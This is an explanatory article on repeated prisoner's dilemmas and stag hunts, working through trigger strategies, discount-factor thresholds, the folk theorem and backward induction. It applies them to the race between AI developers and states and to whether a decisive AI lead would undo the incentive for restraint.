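# How Repeated Play Turns a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, and Whether a Decisive AI Lead Would Undo It

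## The two games and the question

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are two games from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Economists, political scientists and philosophers use them to think about cooperation between parties with no authority above them to enforce a bargain, such as rival states or competing firms. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, each prefers to cooperate as long as the other does too. Two parties who play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with no known last round, can effectively end up in a stag hunt. Writers on AI policy disagree about which game describes the competition to build advanced AI, and about what happens if one competitor could pull so far ahead that there is no next round.

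### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher worked on the puzzle in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which pursued game theory for its possible use in nuclear strategy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. The mathematician Albert Tucker gave it the name and the story. Police hold two partners in crime in separate cells, and a prosecutor offers both the same deal. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, they get token sentences on a firearms charge. Each is better off confessing whatever the partner does, but both are worse off if they both confess than if they both stay silent.

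The game has two moves, cooperate and defect, and four payoffs. A player who defects on a cooperator gets T (temptation), two cooperators each get R (reward), two defectors each get P (punishment), and a player who cooperates with a defector gets S (the sucker's payoff). The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. The running example uses T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1. In each cell, the row player's payoff comes first.

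| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting yields 4 and cooperating yields 3. If the other player defects, defecting yields 2 and cooperating yields 1. Defecting is better by one point in both cases, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperating.

A player therefore has the same reason to defect whatever they expect the other to do. If the other cooperates with probability p, cooperating brings an expected 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p, and defecting brings an expected 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p. Defecting is better by exactly 1 for every value of p.

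An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperation drops from 2 to 1, but mutual cooperation is not, because either player can go from 3 to 4 by defecting. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 each instead of 2.

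### The stag hunt

The stag hunt comes from a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* in which hunters must all keep to their posts to catch a deer, but each is tempted to leave and chase a passing hare. In *The Stag Hunt* (2001), the philosopher Brian Skyrms gives a hunter a payoff of 3 for hunting hare whatever the other hunter does, 4 for hunting stag together, and 0 for hunting stag alone.

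| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

This game has two equilibria. If the other hunts stag, stag is the better choice (4 against 3), and if the other hunts hare, so is hare (3 against 0). Both hunters prefer the stag, and neither has a reason to betray a partner who is hunting it, but each may doubt that the other will. If the other hunts stag with probability p, stag is worth 4p and hare is worth 3, so a hunter must be more than 75% confident in the other for stag to be the better choice. A hunter who has no idea and puts the chance at one half expects only 2 from stag, so he hunts hare. Game theorists therefore call hare the risk-dominant choice. Skyrms writes that rational players can still coordinate on the stag, but they need a measure of trust to do it.

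The stag hunt is also called the assurance game, a term that goes back to the economist Amartya Sen's *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967). Sen was concerned with how much a society should save, and he compared two games with many players, as Hammond explains in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (2008). In what Sen called the isolation paradox, defecting is best for each person even when everyone else cooperates, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. In the assurance problem, cooperating is best for each person if everyone else cooperates, but not otherwise.

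The two games call for different remedies. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defection still scores one point more however much the players talk, promise and inspect each other, so somebody has to change the payoffs. In a stag hunt the payoffs are already good enough, but the players need grounds for confidence, such as a visible commitment, a way to check on each other, or a record of past cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if one hunter goes for stag on the first day and the other can see it, the second hunter's best reply is to do the same, which removes the difficulty. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the second player does best by exploiting a first player who cooperates.

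A penalty of 1.5 on a player who defects against a cooperator, and on nobody else, turns the prisoner's dilemma in the running example into a stag hunt. The penalty lowers the temptation payoff from 4 to 2.5, below the 3 for mutual cooperation, so the best response to cooperation is now to cooperate. The best response to defection is still to defect, because a lone cooperator gets 1 while two defectors get 2 each, so cooperating is still risky. Retaliation in later meetings can act as this kind of penalty, because a player has future cooperation to lose only if their partner was willing to cooperate.

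### The shadow of the future

Philosophers had the idea long before game theory. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes answers an opponent he calls the Fool, who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever he gains by it. Hobbes replies that nobody survives alone in a state of war, and that people who band together for defence will not knowingly admit a man who has shown that he thinks it reasonable to deceive his allies. Such a man could live among them only by their mistake, which he cannot count on. Skyrms reads the Fool as reasoning correctly about the wrong game, because he ignores what happens after the betrayal.

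The political theorist Michael Taylor reads Hobbes differently. In *Introduction to The Possibility of Cooperation* (1987), he holds that Hobbes in effect treats only a one-shot dilemma, and that the dynamic argument belongs to David Hume. Hobbes's text gives this reading some support. Hobbes restricts the reply to cases where one party has already performed or where some power can compel performance, and he says in the same chapter that agreements bind only under a power able to punish those who break them. Still, the reply depends on what others will do to the Fool later.

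Hume explains how people can cooperate without a sovereign. In *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), two farmers have corn that ripens a day apart. Each would gain from the other's help, but neither expects help in return, so neither gives it, and both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security". Hume's solution is to do a service in the expectation that the other person will return it to keep the exchange going. A person who breaks a promise faces "the penalty of never being trusted again". This penalty is close to what game theorists now call a trigger strategy, which is to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect forever.

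The modern name for this is the shadow of the future, the influence that expected later rounds have on what a player does now. Its strength depends on the discount factor, written δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round relative to the present one. The discount factor combines patience with the probability that there is a next round. If a player values a point next year at 0.9 of a point today, and thinks the relationship has a 0.8 chance of lasting until then, the discount factor is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A payoff of 3 in the next round is then worth 2.16 now, and the same payoff a round later is worth about 1.56. When δ is near 0, the players are back in the one-shot game, which is called the stage game when it is a single round of a longer one. When δ is near 1, the future outweighs almost any gain a player could make today, and the folk theorem, a family of results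 about repeated games, shows how much cooperation sufficiently patient players can sustain.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod, in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (adapted from a 1984 book of that name), concludes that the foundation of cooperation is "not really trust, but the durability of the relationship". Skyrms concludes that the shadow of the future turns the problem of cooperation into a problem of trust. These views are closer than they sound, because durability makes a cooperative equilibrium possible, and whether two parties adopt it depends on trust. Axelrod expects parties to reach this equilibrium by trial and error, as soldiers in opposing trenches did in the First World War, but that requires many rounds and errors that both sides can survive.

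### Racing, pacing and a decisive lead

For AI, the players are two companies, or two states such as the United States and China, and each chooses how fast to develop. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let each of two firms choose any rate of development from zero to a maximum, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means developing at the speed safety research can keep up with. In the running example, a developer that races while its rival paces gets 4, two that pace get 3 each, two that race get 2 each, and one that paces alone gets 1. Fudenberg and Koh write about profit-seeking firms but think their results might also apply to the two states.

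These payoffs are disputed, and whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the payoffs and the stretch of time that a modeller picks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work) as a prisoner's dilemma in which racing dominates. It then rejects that case, partly because racing makes the opponent more likely to race. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that even a single encounter is a stag hunt if the chance of a disaster that ruins both sides is large enough. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a single round is not a dilemma, because two unsafe developers get 2 points each and two safe ones get only 1. The dilemma appears over the whole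 race. Two developers who are always safe can expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping a final loss, so mutual safety pays better once the risk of that loss passes about 13%.

A decisive lead is an advantage so large that the rival can no longer punish the leader or catch up, ending the contest. This requires less than the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", which Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes as an advantage sufficient for complete world domination. A developer could be out of one rival's reach without dominating anybody else. But a decisive lead requires more than being first, because only a lasting advantage could end the contest. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) separates temporary gains, which fade as rivals invest and imitate, from self-reinforcing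 advantages.

Restraint pays in a repeated game because a betrayed rival can retaliate. The worry is that after a decisive AI lead, it no longer could. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind", and that any arms-control arrangement would be very unstable as a result. The commentator Hunter Ash contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which a country can build and hold in reserve against attack. If a rival secretly builds a superior AI that does what its makers want, Ash writes, "There's no mutually assured destruction. They win and you lose." *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes both writers in order to disagree with them.

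Hobbes's Fool already argued that the case for breaking an agreement is strongest when the reward lets a man ignore "not only the dispraise, and revilings, but also the power of other men", as in seizing a kingdom. Hobbes replies that no one can reasonably expect such success, and that a man who does succeed teaches others to take the kingdom from him in the same way. For AI, the first answer is an empirical claim that may or may not hold. The second fails if the lead really is decisive, because no one could then copy the winner.

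An ordinary discount factor allows for the chance that a relationship ends for outside reasons, such as a bankruptcy or a change of government, which affect loyal and disloyal players alike. It does not quite capture a decisive lead, which would come from the defection itself and let the defector keep the gains. The question is whether the prospect of such a lead removes the future that makes restraint worthwhile, or whether enough of that future survives because a lead takes time to build and the rival can respond before it is complete. The answer depends heavily on the detection lag, the time between a rival's defection and its discovery. Axelrod's condition for a stable arms-control agreement was that each side can detect violations before they add up to more than retaliation can deter. Fudenberg and Koh similarly argue that the longer a company's internal AI models stay hidden, the bigger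 the lead it can build before its rival responds.

### The kinds of evidence

Given the payoffs and the discount factor, we can calculate which outcomes are equilibria, but when there are several, mathematics alone usually cannot tell us which one the two parties will reach. Formal models of AI races are further limited because the modelers choose the payoffs, and a result can depend heavily on a few of those numbers, as the 13% threshold above does. These models are useful for showing which assumptions a conclusion needs.

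In experiments, people often do not behave as the mathematics supposes. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a computer that they knew was following a trigger strategy, so they did not have to guess how their opponent would play. Only 1–3% always played exactly as the theory of rational choice predicts, and only 3–8% did so at least 95% of the time. An equilibrium is a poor forecast of what any one person will do. But a government has advisers, months to think, and far more to lose than a student in a laboratory.

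Historical rivalries have the stakes that laboratory experiments lack, but they are few. When the expected future of a rivalry changed, other things generally changed too, so it is hard to say what caused the cooperation or the collapse. There are no direct observations of whether an AI lead would be decisive, only forecasts and economic reasoning, and Forethought calls its own contribution "speculative and tentative".

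The remaining evidence is the conduct of AI developers and governments themselves. It is the most direct evidence but also the easiest to misread, because racing looks the same from outside in both games. A company may race because it would do so whatever its rivals did, as in a prisoner's dilemma, or because it would gladly slow down if its rivals did too but doesn't believe they would, as in a stag hunt.

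## How repetition makes cooperation an equilibrium

### The trigger strategy and the 0.5 threshold

Suppose two players repeat the running example with no known last round. Player A believes player B follows a trigger strategy. A must choose between cooperating in every round and defecting now.

If A always cooperates, A gets R in this round, R in the next (worth δR today), R in the one after (worth δ²R), and so on. This series adds up to R/(1 − δ). If A defects now, A gets T once. B then defects in every later round, A's best reply is to defect as well, and A collects P from then on, which is worth δP/(1 − δ) today. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

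R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ T(1 − δ) + δP, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the running example, the minimum discount factor is (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 0.5. If A defects, A gains one point today and loses one point in every later round. At a discount factor of 0.5, those later losses are worth 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1 point today, which equals the gain.

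| Discount factor | Value of always cooperating | Value of defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.00 | 5.33 |
| 0.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 0.72 | 10.71 | 9.14 |
| 0.9 | 30.00 | 22.00 |

A gains nothing by waiting to defect, because the comparison is the same in every round as long as both have cooperated so far. If both players follow the trigger strategy and δ is at least 0.5, neither does better by changing strategy alone, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium outcome. No other threat can sustain permanent cooperation at a lower δ, because A can always get at least 2 a round by defecting, and the trigger strategy already holds A to 2. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) includes a prisoner's dilemma with the same threshold. Its only equilibrium when δ is below 0.5 is for both players to defect in every round, but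 at 0.5 there are many others.

The sucker's payoff S does not appear in the formula because A is certain that B follows the trigger strategy, so A never expects to cooperate alone. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Andres, 2023) shows that the threshold depends on S if A has any doubt about B's strategy.

The threshold rises with the temptation to defect. *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen 2005) gives a textbook example in which cooperation pays 5, betrayal 10 and mutual defection 0. The threshold is again 0.5, and Rasmusen concludes that only extremely impatient players would defect. That holds for these payoffs, but the temptation is much larger in *War and Peace*, the game theorist Robert Aumann's Nobel lecture (Aumann 2005). In his game, Rowena can give herself and Colin 10 each, or take 100 and leave him 1. Colin can cancel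 the division so that both get nothing, and he threatens to do so forever after if she is ever greedy. Greed brings Rowena an extra 90 today and costs her 10 in every later year, so the threat works only if a dollar next year is worth at least 90 cents to her now.

Thomas Schelling, who shared the prize with Aumann, suggested that people can sometimes reduce the temptation to cheat by dividing one large bargain into a series of smaller ones, so that a cheat gains only one part and loses the rest. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), economists took more than forty years to formalize this argument, and the argument may explain why disarmament tends to be gradual.

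### The folk theorem

The trigger strategy supports one outcome, mutual cooperation in every round. The folk theorem covers all the others, using the concepts of feasible and minmax payoffs. A pair of average payoffs is feasible if the players can produce it by some pattern of moves, which may include taking turns or following a shared coin toss. A player's minmax payoff is the most the player can get when the other player chooses moves to keep that payoff as low as possible. In the running example it is 2, because the other player does the most harm by defecting, and the best response is to defect too, which yields 2.

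For two players the theorem is then as follows. Take any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than their minmax payoff. There is some discount factor below 1 such that, for all higher discount factors, the repeated game has an equilibrium with exactly those averages. (The average here is the discounted total multiplied by 1 − δ, so that a steady 3 a round averages 3.)

The folk theorems are so named because the early results were folklore that nobody explicitly claimed to have written, according to Rosenmüller's *Folk Theorems*. Game theorists knew the basic result in the 1950s, according to Sorin's *Aumann and Game Theory* (2023), and some of the ideas are in Luce and Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957). Schelling put the economic point in words in 1956, when he wrote that many agreements are enforceable only because the parties recognise "future opportunities for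 agreement" that cheating would destroy. In 1959, Aumann gave the first formal definition of the endlessly repeated game, including its strategies and payoffs.

In the classical version, the other players hold a defector to the minmax payoff forever, without any requirement that they would want to. Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971) used a milder punishment. Sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome they all prefer to a stage-game equilibrium by threatening to return to that equilibrium forever. They would be willing to carry out this threat, and it works with discounting, but it cannot support outcomes that require a harsher punishment. In the mid-1970s Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and independently Ariel Rubinstein, recovered the full range of outcomes with threats that players would carry out, but only for players who do not discount the future.

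In 1986, Fudenberg and Maskin proved the full result for two players who discount the future only slightly and whose threats are credible. With three or more players, they needed an extra condition: the players' interests must differ enough that the group can reward those who carry out a punishment. They showed why with a game in which all three players always receive the same payoff. Nobody in that game can hurt a defector without being hurt equally, so some of the outcomes in the classical theorem cannot be sustained.

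Friedman's version is enough for the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual defection, at 2 points each, is both the stage game's equilibrium and the worst outcome that either player can force on the other. The later work matters for games in which rivals can push each other below the ordinary competitive outcome, as two firms can by flooding a market.

### Whether a player would carry out the threat

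An equilibrium can depend on a threat that nobody would carry out, because a player whose threat works never has to act on it. Reinhard Selten's stricter requirement, subgame perfection, tests such threats by requiring the strategies to be an equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points reached only if a player breaks the pattern.

The trigger strategy's threat is credible in the prisoner's dilemma. Once someone has defected, each player expects the other to defect forever. A player who cooperated alone would then get 1 instead of 2 in that round and wouldn't change what the other does later, so each player's best reply is to carry out the threat and defect.

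Colin's threat fails because, once Rowena has been greedy, cancelling the division leaves him with 0 a year when he could have 1, so he would prefer to give in. Aumann fixes this by having Colin punish her only until her greed has become unprofitable. If he doesn't, Rowena punishes him by taking the greedy share again, and any player who skips a punishment is punished next. Aumann compares this to a speeding driver who doesn't offer a policeman a bribe because he fears the policeman would report it, while the policeman fears the driver would report him for taking it.

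With discounting, this chain of punishments can fail. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which punishing hurts the punisher more than the target. Each new layer of punishment then has to last longer than the one beneath it, and eventually the extra rounds are too far in the future to deter anyone. In their own construction for two players, after any defection both players hold each other to the minmax payoff for a fixed number of rounds and then return to cooperating. If either player stops punishing early, the fixed number of rounds starts over.

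In the running example, with a discount factor of 0.72, such a punishment needs to last only two rounds. Two rounds of mutual defection lower the defector's payoff by 0.72 + 0.52 = 1.24 points, more than the 1 point gained by defecting. Real rivals have good reason to prefer this to the trigger strategy, because under endless mutual defection the victim also loses a point a round, and both would be better off if they agreed to start again.

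Tit for Tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, is well known to fail subgame perfection. Suppose both players follow it and B defects once. If A retaliates, as the strategy requires, they take turns defecting, and A gets 4, 1, 4, 1 and so on. If A cooperates instead, they return to 3 each, which is better for A whenever δ is above 0.5. But Tit for Tat deters a first defection only when δ is at least 0.5, so (except at exactly 0.5) players patient enough to be deterred by the threat would rather not carry it out.

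### Defection that the other player cannot see

All these results assume that each player learns the other's move after every round. If B never finds out that A is defecting, A gets 4 in every round instead of 3, so A does better by defecting however patient it is. In the game itself, B would notice getting 1 instead of 3, but in real rivalries payoffs are noisy and may arrive years late.

In the intermediate case, A can defect for L rounds before B finds out and starts to punish. A then gets 4 for L rounds and 2 afterwards, so by the same algebra as before, cooperation requires δ^L ≥ 0.5. The discount factor must be at least 0.5 if L is 1, meaning that B finds out before the next round, 0.71 if L is 2, 0.84 if L is 4 and 0.92 if L is 8. Two players with a discount factor of 0.72 can therefore sustain cooperation with a detection lag of two rounds but not three.

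False alarms cause a different problem. If there is a 1% chance in each round that one player wrongly believes the other has defected, two players who follow the trigger strategy will cooperate for about 100 rounds on average and then never again. Under Tit for Tat, an error sets off a long run of alternating defections but doesn't end cooperation for good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in a long game, any fixed error rate below one half eventually lowers two Tit for Tat players' average payoff to what they would get by choosing at random, which is 2.5 in the running example. The usual remedy is to forgive some defections. By a formula from Per Molander that the encyclopedia quotes, players in the running example should forgive half of them. Forgiving more than that invites exploitation.

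Patience cannot always make up for poor information. Fudenberg and Maskin cite work by Radner, Myerson and Maskin in which players cannot observe each other's moves and results depend partly on luck. In that work, even almost perfectly patient players cannot achieve some outcomes that the folk theorem would allow.

### A victim who can no longer punish

The P in the threshold formula is what the defector gets each round after the victim retaliates. If weaker retaliation leaves the defector with X a round instead, the threshold becomes (4 − 3)/(4 − X). It rises from 0.5 when X is 2 to 0.67 when X is 2.5 and 0.91 when X is 2.9. Once X reaches 3, no discount factor below 1 is high enough to sustain cooperation, because the defector does at least as well after the betrayal as before it. If the victim can do nothing and X is 4, the defector gains a point in every round forever, so betrayal becomes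 more attractive the more patient the defector is.

The folk theorem assumes that the players face the same game in each round, whatever they did in earlier ones. A betrayal that disarms the victim, as a decisive lead in AI might, changes the game in later rounds, so the theorem does not cover it.

Schelling's work on nuclear deterrence was largely about keeping the power to punish. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, he argued that deterrence works only if retaliatory weapons can survive an attack, so a country that wants to prevent war should protect its missiles before its cities.

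### A known last round

Now suppose both players know they will play exactly three rounds, with no discounting. Each would get 9 points if both cooperated throughout, and 6 if both defected throughout.

Round three is the last, so the players face the one-shot game and both defect. In round two, both know they will both defect in round three whatever they do now, so neither can reward cooperation or punish betrayal, and both defect again. In round one they can foresee all of this, so they defect there as well. This reasoning, called backward induction, works just as well for 20 rounds or 20,000. Rasmusen shows that every equilibrium of the finite game leads to defection in every round, even those that rely on less credible threats.

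The players don't need to know which round is the last. The induction can start from an upper limit on the number of rounds, if both players know the limit and each knows that the other knows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a shopkeeper who cannot make more than one sale a second or live a thousand years, and so cannot deal with the same customer more than a trillion times. That limit hardly seems a reason for the shopkeeper to cheat today. According to the encyclopedia, the argument requires both people to have absurdly precise knowledge of when their dealings will stop being worthwhile, and of each other's calculations about it.

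A constant chance of ending does not set off backward induction. If a relationship has an 80% chance of surviving each year, it will almost certainly end within a few decades, but in any year the parties reach, they can expect as many more years as they could at the start. The discount factor can therefore include the risk of an ending.

Cooperation depends on how much future remains, and Benoît and Krishna write in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (1998) that an endless game is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for it. They consider an endless prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 0, and the discount factor slowly falls towards 0.5, never reaching it. If betrayal pays 5, cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 0.6. The discount factor eventually drops below that, cooperation becomes impossible from then on, and the players can reason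 backwards to defection in the first round. If betrayal pays 4, the threshold is 0.5, so the discount factor always stays above it and cooperation can survive. A foreseeable date after which the future counts for too little therefore has the same effect as a last round. Players can cooperate in some finite games if the stage game has several equilibria, because they can threaten to play a bad one at the end, but the prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium.

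### Slight doubt about the other player

Backward induction also requires each player to be sure that the other is rational, sure that the other is sure, and so on. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) show that a small doubt can change the outcome. In their model, one player, Column, believes there is a small probability q that the other player, Row, can only play Tit for Tat. Row is in fact an ordinary rational player, and both know how many rounds there will be.

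If Row defects after Column has cooperated, Column learns that Row is not a Tit for Tat player. Backward induction then applies, and both defect until the end. Row therefore has a reason to imitate Tit for Tat and keep Column unsure. Column can try cooperating until Row defects. With probability q, this leads to mutual cooperation in all n remaining rounds. Otherwise, at worst, Column cooperates in one round while Row defects. When n is large, the possible gain outweighs that risk even if q is small.

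Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on q and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. With the payoffs of the running example, their formula implies that Row is certain to play Tit for Tat while more than 8/q + 2 rounds remain. If q is 10%, Row does so until 82 rounds remain, so a game of 1,000 rounds would be mostly cooperative. The formula doesn't guarantee any cooperation in a game of three rounds, or even fifty. They acknowledge that the limit is also very loose. In one case it allows for defection in the last ten rounds, although defection should occur only in the final one.

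Even if Column knows that Row is rational, cooperation can last as long as Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row then keeps pretending not to be rational, and Column pretends to believe it, because both profit. But the kind of doubt matters. If Column only suspects that Row might enjoy mutual cooperation for its own sake, and nobody has any doubts about Column, the players defect throughout. If each suspects this of the other, they can cooperate until near the end, but they won't necessarily do so.

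*Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* reaches a similar result by relaxing the assumption that the number of rounds is common knowledge. Even a very small departure from that assumption makes cooperation possible in a finite game. Backward induction is valid, but its conclusion requires more shared certainty than real rivals usually have.

### Many equilibria

Fudenberg and Maskin showed that doubt about an opponent's rationality can support many outcomes besides cooperation in a finite game. By choosing what kind of irrational opponent the players think they might face, a theorist can support almost any outcome that the folk theorem allows in an endless game, even if the probability of meeting such an opponent is tiny.

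The endless game has many equilibria. Defecting in every round is one at every discount factor, because a player who expects the other always to defect can do no better than 2 points a round. Other equilibria favor one player. Suppose that A always cooperates, while B repeatedly cooperates for three rounds and then defects in the fourth. B averages 3.25 points a round and A only 2.5, but A still does better than the 2 points from mutual defection. At a discount factor of 0.8, the threat of permanent defection is enough to keep both players to this pattern.

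Rasmusen concludes that it is meaningless to claim that some behaviour arises in a subgame-perfect equilibrium of an endless game, since practically any behaviour does. Sorin similarly argues that repetition enables cooperation but does not by itself enforce it. He and Aumann proved in 1989 that repetition leads to cooperation in two-player games where the players' interests coincide, their memories are limited and each has slight doubts about the other, but the prisoner's dilemma is not such a game.

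Two patient players in the running example could therefore settle on 3 points each or 2 points each. To choose between the trigger strategy and permanent defection, a player needs to guess which one the other has chosen. A player who guesses wrong may cooperate alone for a round, so the sucker's payoff matters here, although it didn't affect the 0.5 threshold.

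## Why the repeated game is a stag hunt

### The repeated game in four cells

Skyrms reduces this guess to a small table. He supposes that each player chooses either the trigger strategy or defecting in every round before the first round begins, and that after each round there is a 0.6 chance of another. He uses the stage payoffs from the running example.

Two trigger players cooperate in every round, so each can expect 3/(1 − 0.6) = 7.5 points in total. Two players who always defect can expect 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5 each. When a trigger player meets a player who always defects, the trigger player gets 1 and the defector gets 4 in the first round, and after that both defect. The later rounds add an expected 0.6 × 5 = 3 points for each player, so the trigger player can expect 4 and the defector 7.

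| | Other uses the trigger strategy | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger strategy** | 7.5, 7.5 | 4, 7 |
| **Always defect** | 7, 4 | 5, 5 |

If the other player uses the trigger strategy, it is best to use it too (7.5 rather than 7). If the other player always defects, it is best to always defect (5 rather than 4). Both players prefer 7.5 to 5, so this is a stag hunt. It differs a little from the hunters' game, where hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does. Here, a player who always defects gets more if the other uses the trigger strategy (7 rather than 5). Skyrms still counts such games as stag hunts because they have the same conflict between risk and mutual benefit.

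Below a continuation probability of 0.5, the table is still a prisoner's dilemma, because always defecting is then better even against a trigger player.

Players could use countless other strategies, and the table covers some of these too. *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation* (2019) points out that Tit for Tat leads to the same moves as the trigger strategy here. Both cooperate throughout with a copy of themselves, and both defect from the second round onwards against a player who always defects. Blonski and Spagnolo (2015), in *Prisoners' other Dilemma*, give another reason for comparing only these two strategies. All cooperative strategies earn the same against a cooperative partner, and none loses less than the trigger strategy against a player who always defects. A player who doubts whether the other will cooperate at all therefore has no reason to choose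 a different cooperative strategy.

### How much confidence cooperation requires

Suppose player A thinks that player B will use the trigger strategy with probability p and will otherwise always defect. If B uses the trigger strategy, A gains the following amount by using it too:

a = R/(1 − δ) − T − δP/(1 − δ).

If B always defects, A loses

b = P − S

by trying to cooperate, because A gets the sucker's payoff once and then defects like B. The trigger strategy is at least as good for A when pa ≥ (1 − p)b, which means that p must be at least

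b/(a + b).

This is the required confidence, the lowest probability that the other player will cooperate conditionally at which a player does at least as well by doing the same. In Skyrms's table, a is 7.5 − 7 = 0.5 and b is 5 − 4 = 1, so A must be at least 1/1.5 = 67% confident that B will cooperate conditionally.

With the payoffs of the running example, the formula simplifies to (1 − δ)/δ. A gives up one point by cooperating in the first round, whatever B does. If B is a trigger player, A gains one point in every later round. At a discount factor of 0.9, those later points are worth nine points now, so A should be willing to give up one point for a one-in-nine chance of getting them.

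| Discount factor | Value today of one point in every later round | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 67% |
| 0.67 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 11% |

At a discount factor of 0.5, the threshold for cooperation to be an equilibrium, A has to be certain that B will cooperate. If A is less certain, cooperation requires a higher discount factor, and how much higher depends on the payoff for cooperating alone. If that payoff is −2 instead of 1, the threshold stays at 0.5, but the confidence A needs at a discount factor of 0.75 doubles from 33% to 67%.

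Forgiveness also raises the required confidence. Two rounds of punishment are enough to deter a defection when the discount factor is 0.72, but a player who returns to cooperation after every two rounds of punishment is exploited again by a constant defector every third round. At that discount factor, choosing this strategy over constant defection requires 81% confidence, while choosing the trigger strategy requires 39%. (In practice a forgiving player would presumably stop forgiving after a few failures, which would lower the 81% figure.) Blonski and Spagnolo accordingly predict that players can be more forgiving when cooperation is less risky.

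Talking can help if it makes the players more confident in each other. In Andres's model, communication raises p above one half but never to certainty. With the running example's payoffs, raising p from 50% to 80% lowers the discount factor needed for cooperation from 0.67 to 0.56. But in this game a promise is weak evidence that a player will cooperate. In Skyrms's table, a player who intends to defect gets 7 if the other cooperates at first and 5 otherwise, so that player also has reason to promise cooperation. Blonski and Spagnolo note that in 1990 Aumann used a game with the same feature to argue that agreeing on an equilibrium does not make it self-enforcing.

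### Possible but risky cooperation

A player who thinks the other equally likely to choose either strategy will cooperate only if a is at least as large as b. Solving for the discount factor gives

δ ≥ (T + P − R − S)/(T − S),

which is (4 + 2 − 3 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 2/3 in the running example. Above this threshold, cooperation is the risk-dominant choice as well as an equilibrium. Between 0.5 and 2/3, cooperation is still an equilibrium but the cautious choice is to defect. Skyrms's own table falls in this band. At even odds the trigger strategy is worth (7.5 + 4)/2 = 5.75 and always defecting is worth (7 + 5)/2 = 6.

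Spagnolo and Blonski drew attention to this problem in a 2001 working paper, also called *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, concluding that cooperation is often "not very plausible, or at least questionable" even when it is an equilibrium. *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo, 2011) instead derived the stricter threshold from axioms that a rule for choosing between equilibria should satisfy, and showed that only one rule satisfies them all. *Cooperation, but no reciprocity* (Breitmoser, 2013) showed that above the same threshold there is an equilibrium that survives small changes in the payoffs and imperfect observation of the other player's moves. In this equilibrium, players cooperate after mutual cooperation, defect after mutual defection, and choose at random after anything else.

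Blonski and Spagnolo connect the threshold to an argument by the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten that gives a reason for assuming even odds. Suppose A doesn't know how confident B is that A will cooperate, and treats every level from 0 to 100% as equally likely. B will cooperate if that confidence is above the required level. If the required level is 67%, A puts the chance that B will cooperate at 33%, below the 67% A needs, so A defects. If the required level is 33%, A puts the chance at 67% and cooperates. A switches at a required level of 50%, which corresponds to a discount factor of 2/3.

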